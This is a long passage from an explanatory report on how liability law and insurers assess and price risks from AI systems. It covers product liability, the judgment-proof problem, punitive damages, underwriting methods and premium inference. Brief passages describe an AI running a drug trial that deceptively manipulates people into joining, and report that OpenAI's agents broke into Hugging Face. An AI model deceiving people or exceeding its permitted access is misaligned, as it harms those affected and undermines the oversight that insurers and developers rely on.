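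The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, which applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court can presume the defect or the link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A company can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person.

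The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't help a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool, or a business that loses money because an AI agent placed the wrong order. The directive therefore gives European underwriters a reason to raise the premium for a medical chatbot, but not for a hiring tool.

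Liability is also harder to establish when AI harms cross borders. Tran imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's open models. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, local courts can deal fairly easily with the company that deployed it, but Meta's liability is unsettled. Tran also describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but the claim never went ahead.

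### Harms that nobody sues over

Some harms are spread too widely to produce a lawsuit. If a faulty shopping assistant costs ten million people $20 each, the total is $200 million, but no one will hire a lawyer over $20. The shoppers might join a class action, in which one case covers all of them. Weil (2024) argues in *The limits of liability* that voters in an election distorted by AI-generated misinformation probably couldn't bring even a class action, although he doubts that this danger is very large.

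Weil also describes harms that a developer makes more likely, but through a chain of causes too long for any court to hold it responsible. For example, a developer might publish details of how it trained a model, which helps its rivals catch up. The leading companies then rush out their next products, and one of these injures people. Trout expects a similar problem when many AI agents from different companies cause harm together, because victims would struggle to attribute it to any one developer.

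### Who pays when a contract divides the bill

A developer's contracts with its customers determine which of them bears a loss. The clinics from the earlier example might pay a developer $60,000 a year for the model behind their chatbot, under a contract that caps the developer's liability at the last twelve months of fees. After settling with the patient for $1.4 million, they could recover at most $60,000 from the developer, even if the model caused all of the harm. The clinics' insurer therefore has to price almost all the risk of a fault that the clinics can't inspect or repair. CSIS says such caps shift the remaining risk to the businesses that use AI, and from them to consumers.

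Developers often take on much of their business customers' copyright risk. In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised, with conditions, to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. Because of such a promise, known as an indemnity, the clinics' insurer could reasonably charge less for copyright risk, while the developer's insurer would have to charge more. The clinics still bear the risk of bad medical advice under these contracts.

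The Wan family's lawyers found a similar contrast in OpenAI's rules for its models. One explanation is that companies guard most firmly against harms they expect to pay for. Another is that copying protected text is easier to define than dangerous medical advice, and a ban on such advice might also block useful answers.

The cap doesn't bind the patient, who never signed the contract and can still sue the developer directly. Weil and Arnold support letting companies divide liability between themselves this way, but not when the harm falls on outsiders, who had no chance to negotiate.

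### When the harm is larger than the company

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this limit affects a company's behaviour and its demand for insurance. If p is the yearly chance of a disaster, L is the harm and A is the company's assets, the company's expected yearly cost is p times the smaller of L and A, instead of p × L.

Suppose an AI developer has $50 billion of assets and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so its expected cost is $50 million. The other 95% doesn't affect its finances. Safety measures that would be excellent value for everybody else can then look like a waste of money to the company:

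| Situation | Expected harm per year | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| No extra precautions | $1 billion | $50 million |
| The chance falls by half, to 0.05% | $500 million | $25 million |
| The harm falls to $200 billion | $200 million | $50 million |

The developer would pay at most $25 million a year to halve the chance of disaster, although this would prevent $500 million of expected harm. It would pay nothing to limit the harm to $200 billion, because it would be bankrupt either way.

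Insurance against the full $1 trillion, if anyone sold it, would cost at least $1 billion a year and save the developer $50 million. Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. Seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the person would never have to bear. In his model, a company that doesn't mind risk buys no insurance against a harm larger than its assets, and a company that dislikes risk buys it only if its assets are above a certain level.

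Real companies buy policies with limits well below their worst case. If the developer had the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly has, and the policy covered this disaster, the insurer's expected payment would be $300,000 a year, or 0.03% of the expected harm. The expected payment would be the same if the disaster could cause $10 trillion of harm instead of $1 trillion.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, since a company can avoid liability by taking reasonable care. Suppose a developer's expected liability is $50 million a year, and that it could halve the chance of disaster for $30 million a year, which courts would count as reasonable care. Under strict liability, this precaution would save the developer only $25 million, so the developer wouldn't take it. Under negligence, the precaution would save the full $50 million, so the developer would pay for it.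 Lawmakers face a trade-off, because negligence can make a company with too few assets more careful while leaving victims with more of the remaining harm.

The result depends partly on Shavell's assumption that taking care takes effort instead of money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) showed that strict liability can produce more care if care costs money. A company can't lose in court what it has already spent on safety, which makes safety slightly cheaper. But the discount is tiny for rare disasters. If a developer spent $1 billion on safety, it would have $1 billion less to lose in an event with a 0.1% chance, an expected saving of only $1 million.

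Trout cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem, but he sees little sign of it at the major AI developers, partly because they control enormous assets. Those assets could cover accidents costing a few billion dollars, but not the $1 trillion case. Even a rich developer may lose much of its wealth in the accident, since much of its value depends on investors' hopes for its future. Trout also doubts that insurance could do much about the problem at these companies and expects it to help more with smaller developers.

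### Charging for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts charge companies for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, through punitive damages awarded on top of compensation. Weil would also make developers strictly liable by treating the training and release of AI systems they can't predict or control as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like blasting with dynamite.

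Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it can't find enough volunteers honestly, manipulates people into joining. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, but he would add punitive damages because the system deceived people in a way that neither its developer nor its user intended, and a more capable system with the same fault might cause a catastrophe.

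Whether this works depends on how often near misses happen. Suppose there are 1,000 near misses for each $1 trillion catastrophe. The developer with a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe then expects one near miss a year. If each costs it $1 billion in punitive damages, its expected cost rises to the full expected harm, and it can afford to pay. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the damages would have to be $100 billion each time, twice what the developer owns. Weil uses the same two ratios and concedes that punitive damages probably wouldn't work in the second case.

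Even if the scheme worked, premiums might not include the charge, because, as Shavell notes, American law sometimes forbids insurance against punitive damages. Where it does, the developer would have a stronger reason to be careful, but its premium wouldn't reflect the risk of catastrophe.

Courts currently award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have no precedent for basing them on harm that didn't happen. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes removing both limits, but he calls these changes "big asks" of the courts and thinks legislation is more likely to achieve them. Legislation could also require developers to carry insurance.

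Calculating the damages may be a bigger problem. To set them after the drug trial, a court would need to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that has never occurred. If it put the chance ten times too high, the developer would owe $10 billion instead of $1 billion. Weil accepts that courts would need better methods and asks AI safety researchers to develop them. The difficulty of estimating damages also weakens his reply to people who fear that liability would hold back useful AI. He argues that liability would slow a developer only when the expected harm began to rival the benefits, but that is true only if the damages are roughly right.

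Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes, for example by training a model out of small, visible deceptions while leaving the underlying fault in place. Weil agrees that this could happen, and he would award punitive damages only where the cheapest ways to prevent the small harm would also reduce the large risk. Courts would have to make another difficult judgment to apply that test.

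Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments set up proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because he thinks liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. He concedes that some problems need other tools. A company that pays for all the harm it causes still has too little reason to fund safety research that its competitors can copy, so he suggests prizes and subsidies. Strong liability in one country might drive developers to another, where victims would struggle to collect damages. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and officials who use AI worry more about politics than about damages.

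## How do insurers estimate the risk of an AI system?

Even when the law makes a company pay for a harm, an underwriter has to estimate how often the harm will happen and what each claim will cost. Underwriters can base these estimates on past claims, imagined accidents, or tests of the system itself, but all three are difficult for AI, and many insurers don't attempt any of them. Joerg Proeve, a consultant to insurers, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that technology companies can buy an ordinary errors and omissions policy with an AI clause added. The insurer sets the premium by revenue, headcount, industry and earlier claims, as it would for a company that sells payroll software.

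### Fitting past claims

To price car insurance, an actuary calculates the claim frequency by dividing the number of past claims by the number of policy-years (one policy-year is one customer insured for one year). The actuary then raises the average cost of a claim for inflation, adds an allowance for claims that haven't arrived or settled yet, and multiplies the result by the frequency. This method requires many similar customers, a record of what their claims cost, and a risk that changes slowly.

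A short claims record gives only a rough estimate of how often claims occur. If the insurer of the 1,000 chatbot firms receives five claims in its first six months, the observed frequency is 1% a year, but the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. At $1 million a claim, expected annual claims per firm could then be as low as $3,200 or as high as $23,300, compared with a premium of $16,000. To be 90% sure of coming within 5% of the true frequency, the insurer would need about 1,080 claims, which would take 108 years at ten claims a year.

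Actuaries usually combine a short claims record with a larger one from similar business. Under one standard rule, five claims would get a weight of about 7%, and the other 93% would have to come from elsewhere. Trout and colleagues suggest estimating the cost of AI claims from accidents that didn't involve AI. A chatbot that reproduces a protected text, for example, leads to much the same legal bill as an employee who does it. The frequency of claims is harder to estimate this way, because a chatbot can make the same mistake with thousands of customers in a day, far more than an employee could.

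Insurers already have some AI claims, but they may not recognise them. In a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, a fifth of insurance professionals said that clients had suffered losses or made claims because of AI. Paige Cheasley, who leads the broker's technology practice in Canada, says it can be hard to tell whether AI caused a loss or was only part of a larger problem. If an insurer records a hiring discrimination claim without noting that software rejected the applicants, it can't use that claim later to price AI. Public incident databases don't make up for the missing claims data, since they rarely record what an incident cost.

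Lawsuits are a possible substitute, and Testudo builds its underwriting on them, although Proeve calls Testudo's dataset thin. The counts also depend on the source. Trout and colleagues cite about 800 suits by American consumers in 2025 alone, but their own search of a George Washington University database found only 173 suits over generative AI from 2023 to 2025. The two sources probably define an AI lawsuit differently, but an underwriter would still get a very different claim frequency from each.

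Claims data also become outdated as models change. Trout and colleagues put the doubling time for the length of task that AI agents can complete at roughly four months. At that pace, the length would double nine times in three years, so a claim that took three years to settle would concern a system that could handle tasks only about a five-hundredth as long as the newest systems could. Old claims may remain useful for estimating the cost of harms after they have stopped being useful for estimating their frequency, because what a jury awards for a death doesn't depend much on which model gave the advice.

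### Building loss scenarios

An underwriter with no claims data can describe a possible accident, estimate how likely each step is, and calculate the expected cost. Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI tool that might misapply a new tax rule. The underwriter guesses that there is a 5% chance of this in any year and a 20% chance that the staff won't notice. If both happen, the bad advice would reach 40 clients, a quarter of whom would claim $60,000 each. That is a 1% chance of a $600,000 loss, so expected claims are $6,000 a year. The underwriter would repeat this for other accidents and add the results.

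Errors in a scenario's estimates multiply. If the estimates of both probabilities, the share of clients who claim, and the cost per claim were each half the true value, expected claims would be $96,000 instead of $6,000. Scenarios are therefore more useful for estimating how large a loss could be and which policies it would affect than for setting a price.

The best public evidence of how underwriters judge such scenarios comes from the Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for firms that underwrite at Lloyd's of London. In 2025 it asked members about 65 AI accidents, some invented and some based on real events, and received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. It scored how plausible each accident was, from one to five, using answers about whether customers already used AI in that way and whether the AI was making real decisions. It then scored the likely loss, also from one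 to five, as a share of a typical policy's limit, and multiplied the two scores. Only four scenarios drew enough responses for it to report:

| Scenario | Plausibility (out of 5) | Size of loss (out of 5) | Overall (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives professional clients wrong advice | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| AI malfunction shuts down a firm's systems | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| Self-driving car injures its passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
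| Product designed or made by AI has to be recalled | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

An insurer can't turn these scores into premiums. An almost certain but trivial accident scores five, and so does a nearly impossible one that would use up the whole policy limit, although the insurer must hold far more capital for the second.

The samples are also small. The published percentages for the wrong-advice scenario fit 19 respondents, so the 89% who called customers' precautions adequate would be 17 people. Across all the scenarios, 82% of responses rated customers' precautions as adequate at least to prevent a severe loss. Many respondents found the questions hard to answer because they had few claims to learn from and little information from customers. Trout and colleagues contrast this confidence with a Deloitte survey in which only one business in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.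 The two surveys asked about different things, but the underwriters had little evidence for their confidence. They also answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an accident that few of them are likely to have had in mind.

### Testing the system

Insurers can estimate an AI system's risk by testing it. The tester decides what counts as a failure, runs the system on many realistic tasks and counts the failures. Trout and colleagues call this a performance evaluation and think its results can be used in place of the tables of past claims that actuaries normally use. They also recommend red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, to find out how bad a failure could be.

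This works best for error-rate policies like Munich Re's aiSure. An insurer might price the earlier lender's policy as follows, using invented numbers. The lender's tool evaluates 50,000 loan applications a year. The policy covers errors above 2%, or 1,000 errors, and pays $2,000 for each one beyond that. If the tool's true error rate were 3%, it would make 1,500 errors and the insurer would pay $1 million.

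Before selling the policy, the insurer runs the tool on 1,000 old applications for which it knows the right decision. The tool gets 15 wrong, an error rate of 1.5%. If that were the true rate, the insurer would almost never pay. But a tool with a true rate of 2.3% could make only 15 errors in 1,000 by luck. If the insurer considered every error rate equally likely before the test, it should now see about a 15% chance that the true rate is above 2%. In those cases the tool would make about 130 excess errors a year on average, which would cost $260,000. The expected payment is therefore 15% of $260,000, or about $40,000 a year.

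Almost all of that $40,000 is a charge for uncertainty about the true rate. The table shows how that uncertainty changes if the insurer tests more or fewer applications and still measures 1.5%. The third column gives the range of plausible true rates (a 95% confidence interval). The fourth gives the fair premium at each end of that range, which would just cover expected claims, with nothing for expenses or profit.

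| Applications tested | Errors found | Plausible true rate | Fair premium across that range | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 0.31% to 4.32% | $0 to $2.3 million | $375,000 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.84% to 2.46% | $0 to $460,000 | $40,000 |
| 10,000 | 150 | 1.27% to 1.76% | about $0 | under $100 |

For the same tool and the same measured rate, the expected payment is more than nine times as high with 200 tests as with 1,000. An underwriter who expected low error rates before testing would get smaller figures, especially in the first row, so the premium after a small test depends heavily on the underwriter's initial beliefs. A lender who is confident in the tool has a good reason to pay for more tests.

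More tests don't help if the tool changes afterward. Suppose the insurer tests the tool on 10,000 applications and charges almost nothing for coverage, but halfway through the year the supplier updates the underlying model and the error rate rises from 1.5% to 3%. The tool will then make 1,125 errors over the year, and the insurer will owe $250,000. The insurer could avoid this by requiring a new test after every update or by covering only the version it tested.

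Liability insurance is much harder to price in this way, because the insurer pays for rare, expensive claims instead of common, cheap errors. Suppose each of the 1,000 chatbot firms holds 100,000 conversations a year. If each firm has a 1% yearly chance of a claim, that is one claim in ten million conversations. If the insurer tests 10,000 conversations and finds no dangerous answers, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than three in 10,000 are dangerous, which still allows up to 30 dangerous answers a year at each firm. The insurer would also need to know how many patients follow a dangerous answer, how many of them are injured and how many sue, which no test of the chatbot can measure.

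### From a test result to a premium

The AIUC report recommends that insurers estimate the cost of a failure from incident records and red teaming, and its probability from performance evaluations. They should measure usage by the number of requests the customer sends to the model, because revenue and headcount are poor guides to how heavily a firm relies on AI. The insurer then makes the other adjustments in the report's pricing formula.

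Suppose a bank's AI customer service agent handles two million conversations a year. The insurer expects one claim per 100 million conversations, at an average cost of $500,000 per claim, so expected claims are $10,000 a year. The underwriter multiplies this by 0.75 because the bank has good safeguards, by 1.5 because mistakes in finance can involve regulators, and by 1.2 because the bank relies on a model that many other customers use. The result is $13,500. Dividing by 0.9 to leave a 10% profit gives a premium of $15,000. A bank with weak safeguards might get a multiplier of 1.25 instead of 0.75 and pay $25,000.

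The numbers are invented, but a 25% discount for good safeguards is within the range that insurers use elsewhere. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance and about 40% in nuclear insurance. Safeguards also seem to make a measurable difference in AI. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from models of similar ability and age, the results varied widely between developers, and Trout and colleagues attribute most of this to differences in safeguards. That supports charging different prices, but an insurer can only learn whether the right multiplier is 0.75 or 0.4 by comparing the claims of customers with different safeguards.

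The underwriter also has to know what the customer's system does. Trout and colleagues would ask whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how often staff override it, and whether it deals with the public. They would like model developers to supply some of this information automatically, including which model version the customer is running, whether its content filters are on, and how often it takes important actions such as moving money. An insurer with that data could notice when a lender's supplier had updated its model, or when a customer support chatbot had started giving financial advice.

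### Is AI becoming safer per use?

AIUC has tried to calculate the rate of AI incidents relative to usage, similar to deaths per mile driven. It made one index of incidents and one of usage, set both to 1 in 2023, and compared their growth up to 2025.

The incident index averages four series. One counts reports about generative AI in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on press coverage and volunteers. Another counts lawsuits over generative AI. The other two come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and combine figures such as complaints about content, banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index averages the number of people using Gemini and ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on access to models. AIUC gives business spending double weight because the other measures mostly reflect consumer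 use.

By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 and the usage index to 19.3, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%. The fall ranged from 69% to 89% when AIUC left out one series at a time. AIUC also left out every pair of series, and the ratio fell in 35 of the 36 versions. It rose only when AIUC left out both public incidents and lawsuits, so that only the two developers' own figures remained. AIUC attributes that exception largely to missing data for 2023.

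The individual series are weaker than this consistency suggests. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that press attention affects how many incidents people report, and they suspect that growing underreporting is the larger problem. A developer that spends more on detecting abuse will ban more accounts even if abuse hasn't increased, and its ban count includes harms it prevented as well as harms that happened. Newer models process far more text to answer the same question, so usage can appear to rise even if people ask no more questions than before. The series have at most three yearly data points, and some have no figures for 2023.

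The index includes one comparison within a single company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so moderation per message fell by only about 12%. Better detection may hide a larger improvement, as AIUC believes, but the comparison is still a reason to treat the 80% figure with caution.

Even if the 80% figure is right, an insurer couldn't cut its prices by 80%. A customer whose use of AI grew as fast as the usage index would have nearly four times as many incidents in 2025 as in 2023, and an insurer that charged by headcount would collect no extra premium for them. The cost of each incident may also be rising. Trout and colleagues contrast a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented with a lawsuit by a Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, which says false claims in Google's AI search results cost it contracts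 worth tens of millions of dollars. If the average incident became five times as expensive, that would cancel out an 80% fall in incidents per use.

### Do tests predict losses?

In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re published a report arguing that current AI evaluations aren't good enough for insurers. According to *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026), the broker objects that developers designed these evaluations for other purposes and that they reward measured performance over behaviour in real conditions. Most are benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of tasks. Global Reinsurance reports that Gallagher Re finds benchmarks useful for comparing models but thinks they don't fully capture what happens when instructions are ambiguous.

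Gallagher Re's Ed Pocock says in Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* that AI models may become more alike if developers all train them to do well on the same narrow tests. Similar models are more likely to fail in the same way, so higher benchmark scores could come with more correlated losses.

Trout and colleagues agree that benchmarks are too general for pricing a particular system, so they recommend testing each customer's own system on the tasks it will do. Gallagher Re's criticism applies less strongly to those tests, but nobody has published evidence that they predict claims either. Proeve says an insurer would need to show that test results correlate with both the frequency and the cost of losses across many customers, and he hasn't seen anyone demonstrate this publicly. He also says a measured hallucination rate depends on the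 test questions, the evaluator, the model version and the business using it, so two insurers could test the same chatbot and reach different prices.

Outsiders can't test some AI models. Gallagher Re's example is Anthropic's Mythos, which the company initially released only to a vetted group. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) describes how underwriters would have to price the risk of a model that nobody independent can examine. This problem is most serious for insurers of Anthropic or of companies in the vetted group. An insurer of a clinic that uses a public model can test the clinic's chatbot, but can't inspect the model's training.

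Customers may be a bigger obstacle than developers. Proeve says businesses don't like giving insurers internal data because they worry insurers will use it to dispute claims. Insurers also have a reason not to look too closely. He learned at a cyber insurance firm that an insurer may be sued if it finds a weakness in a customer's network and does nothing about it. Cyber insurers can at least scan a customer's systems from the outside for weak points. A scan of a public chatbot might reveal whether it is easy to trick, but not what the company's internal agents can spend or who approves their decisions.

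Sources also disagree about who should do the testing. Proeve argues that an insurer's own evaluation can't be independent. Trout and colleagues instead argue that outside auditors have too little to lose if they are wrong, while insurers pay for their own mistakes. Their argument is strongest when the company that does the testing also pays the claims. AIUC tests and certifies customers, but according to Proeve, Beazley underwrites the insurance, so AIUC's stake in being right depends on the terms between the two companies.

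### The nine tests of insurability

Insurers often judge a new danger against nine criteria devised by Baruch Berliner. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, applied them to generative AI for the Geneva Association:

| Criterion | Assessment of generative AI |
|---|---|
| Losses are random | It is hard to tell whether failures are random when nobody has systematically validated the system |
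| The largest possible loss is manageable | Faulty code, or a long-running failure in health care or finance, could cause very large losses |
| The average loss is moderate | Misinformation and regulatory fines could be expensive |
| Losses are frequent enough to estimate | There is too little data now, but probably enough in the medium term |
| Insurer and customer have similar information | Insurers struggle to verify the risks and how customers manage them |
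| Premiums are adequate and affordable | Uncertainty raises prices, which may be too high for small firms |
| Limits are acceptable to customers | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Cover is consistent with public policy | Cover for harmful or biased content may conflict with social norms |
| The law permits the cover | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

Jia and colleagues identify the largest possible loss, the average loss and unequal information as the most serious problems. CSIS's summary of their assessment lists loss frequency instead of average loss, but Jia and colleagues expect the shortage of frequency data to ease.

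The case against the average loss seems weaker than the other two. Jia and colleagues themselves say that limited data make this loss hard to estimate. In the Lloyd's survey, more than a third of the responses on system failures put the likely loss at only about 15% of a typical limit, although a quarter indicated that it could reach the full limit. The evidence for unequal information is better. In the Geneva Association's survey of businesses, firms that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered severe failures were the most interested in insurance, which is the pattern adverse selection would produce.

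Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their assessment is a matter of judgment and offer it as a basis for discussion. They also find older kinds of AI much easier to insure, because a system that only sorts loan applications, for example, has a narrow task and measurable errors. An error-rate policy makes most sense for that sort of system. By contrast, Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine points out that people can ask a general language model almost anything, even in a specialised product, so an underwriter can't list every way it might fail.

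### Have insurers learned anything new?

AI insurers get much of their information from others. AIUC's index reorganizes public data from developers, courts and researchers. Red teaming is close to the penetration testing that cyber security firms have long sold, and benchmarks mostly measure what developers wanted to measure. Many underwriters rely on questions about human oversight and governance, from which they learn about the customer's procedures but little about how its AI behaves.

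Testing a customer's own system can reveal risks that the model developer's published scores don't, because two companies can build very different products on one model. Those scores won't show, for example, how often a particular clinic's chatbot gets doses wrong. Armilla has evaluated more than 500 AI systems, according to Proeve, and AIUC puts systems through thousands of simulated attacks before certifying them. Michael von Gablenz, who leads Munich Re's AI insurance team, says in Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules* (2026) that extra underwriting questions aren't enough. His team employs research scientists to measure the risk of models whose inner workings it can't see, and it has developed a separate pricing method for those models.

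Insurers could provide data on what AI failures cost, which developers and researchers usually lack. A developer may know that a model gives dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 conversations. An insurer with enough claims could work out how often such advice leads to a lawsuit and how large the settlements are. It could also check whether the systems that did best in its tests later had the fewest claims. If Munich Re or Armilla has made this comparison, it has not published it, and competing insurers have little reason to share what they find.

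## Do insurance prices track the real chance of harm?

Underwriters know little about the chance of an AI disaster, but they still quote prices, which are often easier to find than the estimates behind them. An outsider could try to work backwards from a premium to the estimate, but the result would depend on what else the premium pays for. Even a correct result would show only what insurers believed, and they have been badly wrong about some dangers and better than governments at judging others.

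### Working backwards from a premium

Trout asked insurers what they would do if the law required developers of the most capable AI models to insure against catastrophes. He concluded that a few insurers might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for an annual premium of about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. These are estimates from conversations, and no developer has paid these prices.

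Suppose a developer buys a $300 million limit at 8%, which costs $24 million a year. If half of that pays for expected claims, the insurer expects to pay $12 million a year, or 4% of the limit. If every claim used up the whole limit, the insurer would expect one about every 25 years. The general rule is:

chance of a full-limit loss = premium rate × share of the premium spent on claims × share of claims costs that comes from full-limit losses

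If half of the insurer's expected claims costs came from smaller accidents, the implied chance would fall from 4% to 2%.

The charge for uncertainty can matter even more. Suppose the insurer sets aside $90 million of capital for this policy and relies on the rest of its business to pay anything beyond that. Its investors want a 20% annual return before tax, as in the chatbot example, which takes $18 million of the premium. Expenses take another $3 million, leaving $3 million for claims, which implies a 1% chance of a full loss.

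| Assumption about the $24 million premium | Implied yearly chance of a $300 million loss |
|---|---|
| Half pays for claims, all of them full-limit losses | 4% |
| Half pays for claims, and full-limit losses are half of the cost | 2% |
| One-eighth pays for claims, all of them full-limit losses | 1% |
| One-eighth pays for claims, and full-limit losses are half of the cost | 0.5% |

An outsider who saw only the premium couldn't tell which row was right, and waiting for losses wouldn't help much. If five developers each bought this policy for five years, the chance of no full loss would be 36% if the true risk were 4% a year, and 78% if it were 1%.

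In 1973, Herbert Denenberg, once Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, presented a similar calculation for nuclear power at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant, where a reactor core partly melted six years later. According to Wood's *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, insurers charged $32,500 for the first $1 million of liability cover on a typical reactor. The price of each further million fell until cover reached $40 million, then stayed at $1,000 up to the $95 million limit. Expenses took 42% of premiums, which left $580 of every $1,000 for claims. Denenberg divided $580 by $1 million and inferred that insurers put the chance of an accident that large at about one in 1,700 per reactor per year. The same arithmetic gives one in 53 for a $1 million accident.

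Wood points out that the calculation assumes insurers make no more than normal profits and don't charge extra for bearing risk. The second assumption is doubtful because the price of each extra million of coverage stopped falling above $40 million, even though larger accidents are rarer. The manager of the nuclear insurance pools said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million, so the price above $40 million may have reflected a minimum charge more than an estimate of the danger.

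The method also gives no information about losses above the limit. Insurers wouldn't sell a reactor owner more than $95 million of cover at any price. They might have thought a larger accident very unlikely but had no way to spread the loss. Wood notes that reading their refusal as an infinite price would absurdly imply that they thought a larger accident was certain. The AI developer's $24 million premium likewise gives no information about losses above $300 million, the most the insurer would pay.

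### Charging for not knowing the odds

Insurers may also charge more because they don't know how likely a loss is. Economists call a risk ambiguous when its probability is uncertain, as with a coin that might be weighted. Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and others have tested how insurance professionals price such risks by asking them to quote premiums for hypothetical cases.

Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, asked professional actuaries to imagine advising a computer manufacturer. The chance of a loss was well defined in some versions of the questionnaire and ambiguous in others. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, extended the work to underwriters and reinsurers. All three groups charged more for ambiguity as well as for risk. Their prices also seemed to depend on reference points, such as the expected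 loss and the fear of insolvency.

*Is Imprecise Knowledge Better Than Conflicting Expertise?*, by Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, describes a later American experiment that separated two kinds of ambiguity. In one, experts agreed on a range of probabilities. In the other, each group of experts gave a precise figure, but the figures differed. Insurers pricing floods, hurricanes and house fires charged more under ambiguity than when they knew the probability. AI risk involves both kinds. A red team might give a range for how often a chatbot fails, while two researchers might give confident but very different chances that a model will cause a disaster.

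The participants were answering questionnaires, so they lost nothing if they priced badly. But a rational insurer also has a reason to charge more for ambiguous risks, and *Ambiguity and insurance* presents a mathematical model of it. The insurer in the model maximises profit but must keep its chance of ruin low across a range of plausible estimates. In general, the more ambiguous its policies are, the more capital it needs, and its customers pay for that capital.

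The insurer of the 1,000 chatbot firms originally believed that each firm had a 1% chance of a $1 million claim, so its $8 million of capital would run out about once in 300 years. Suppose it now thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. It still expects ten claims a year on average, but the chance of 20 or more rises to about 6%, so the capital would run out about once in 16 years. To get back to once in 300 years, it would need about $13 million of capital, and the premium would rise from $16,000 to about $17,250. Someone who inferred the chance of a claim from that premium, still assuming 62.5% of it paid for claims, would get nearly 1.1% instead of 1%.

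The increase is small because the insurer has 1,000 customers and a fairly narrow range of estimates. An insurer covering a handful of frontier developers could not average over many customers in this way, and estimates of those developers' risk vary much more widely. Much of the 6% to 10% that insurers quoted to Trout could therefore be a charge for their uncertainty about the risk. That charge is a real cost of insuring AI, but it would fall if underwriters learned more, even if the models remained equally dangerous.

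### When the lowest estimate wins

Competition can push prices the other way. Suppose a chatbot firm's expected claims are $10,000 a year, and five insurers each estimate that figure independently. Their estimates are right on average, but each has a typical error of $3,000. The firm buys the cheapest policy, so it will usually buy from the insurer with the lowest estimate. That estimate will average about $6,500.

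Under the same formula, the winning insurer would charge about $11,000. Claims, handling and commissions would cost it about $13,400, so it would lose $2,400 a year on the average customer before its investors earned anything. This is the winner's curse, which gets worse with more bidders or larger errors. If the typical error were only $1,000, the winner would charge about $14,300 and roughly break even.

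Experienced insurers can protect themselves from the winner's curse by raising their bids, but only if they know roughly how uncertain their estimates are. They may be slow to learn this from liability claims, which can take a decade to pay out. Some may also underprice to win market share, which Trout lists among the failures critics have documented in other insurance markets. The winner's curse is probably a bigger danger for small AI policies, which a growing number of companies sell, than for policies covering frontier developers. Those developers would have few insurers to choose from and might instead pay a large surcharge for ambiguity about their risk.

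Prices also rise and fall with the supply of insurers' capital. *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that many insurers' profits had fallen by 40% to 50% within two years at the bottom of the last price cycle. If a soft market cut the AI developer's premium by 30% while the insurer's estimate of the chance of harm stayed at 4%, an outsider who still assumed that half the premium covered claims would infer a chance of 2.8%.

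Chernick and colleagues compared the cycle's effect on insurers with the largest loss a nuclear accident could have caused them. A total loss in 1980 would have cost American insurers about $230 million after foreign reinsurance, or around 4% of that year's profits at the listed companies in the study. Most of these companies barely mentioned Three Mile Island in their 1979 annual reports. Having its own money at stake is supposed to make an insurer estimate risk carefully, but this incentive is weaker when the policy limit is small compared with the rest of its business. A large insurer could misprice a $50 million AI policy for years without its shareholders noticing.

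### Nuclear power

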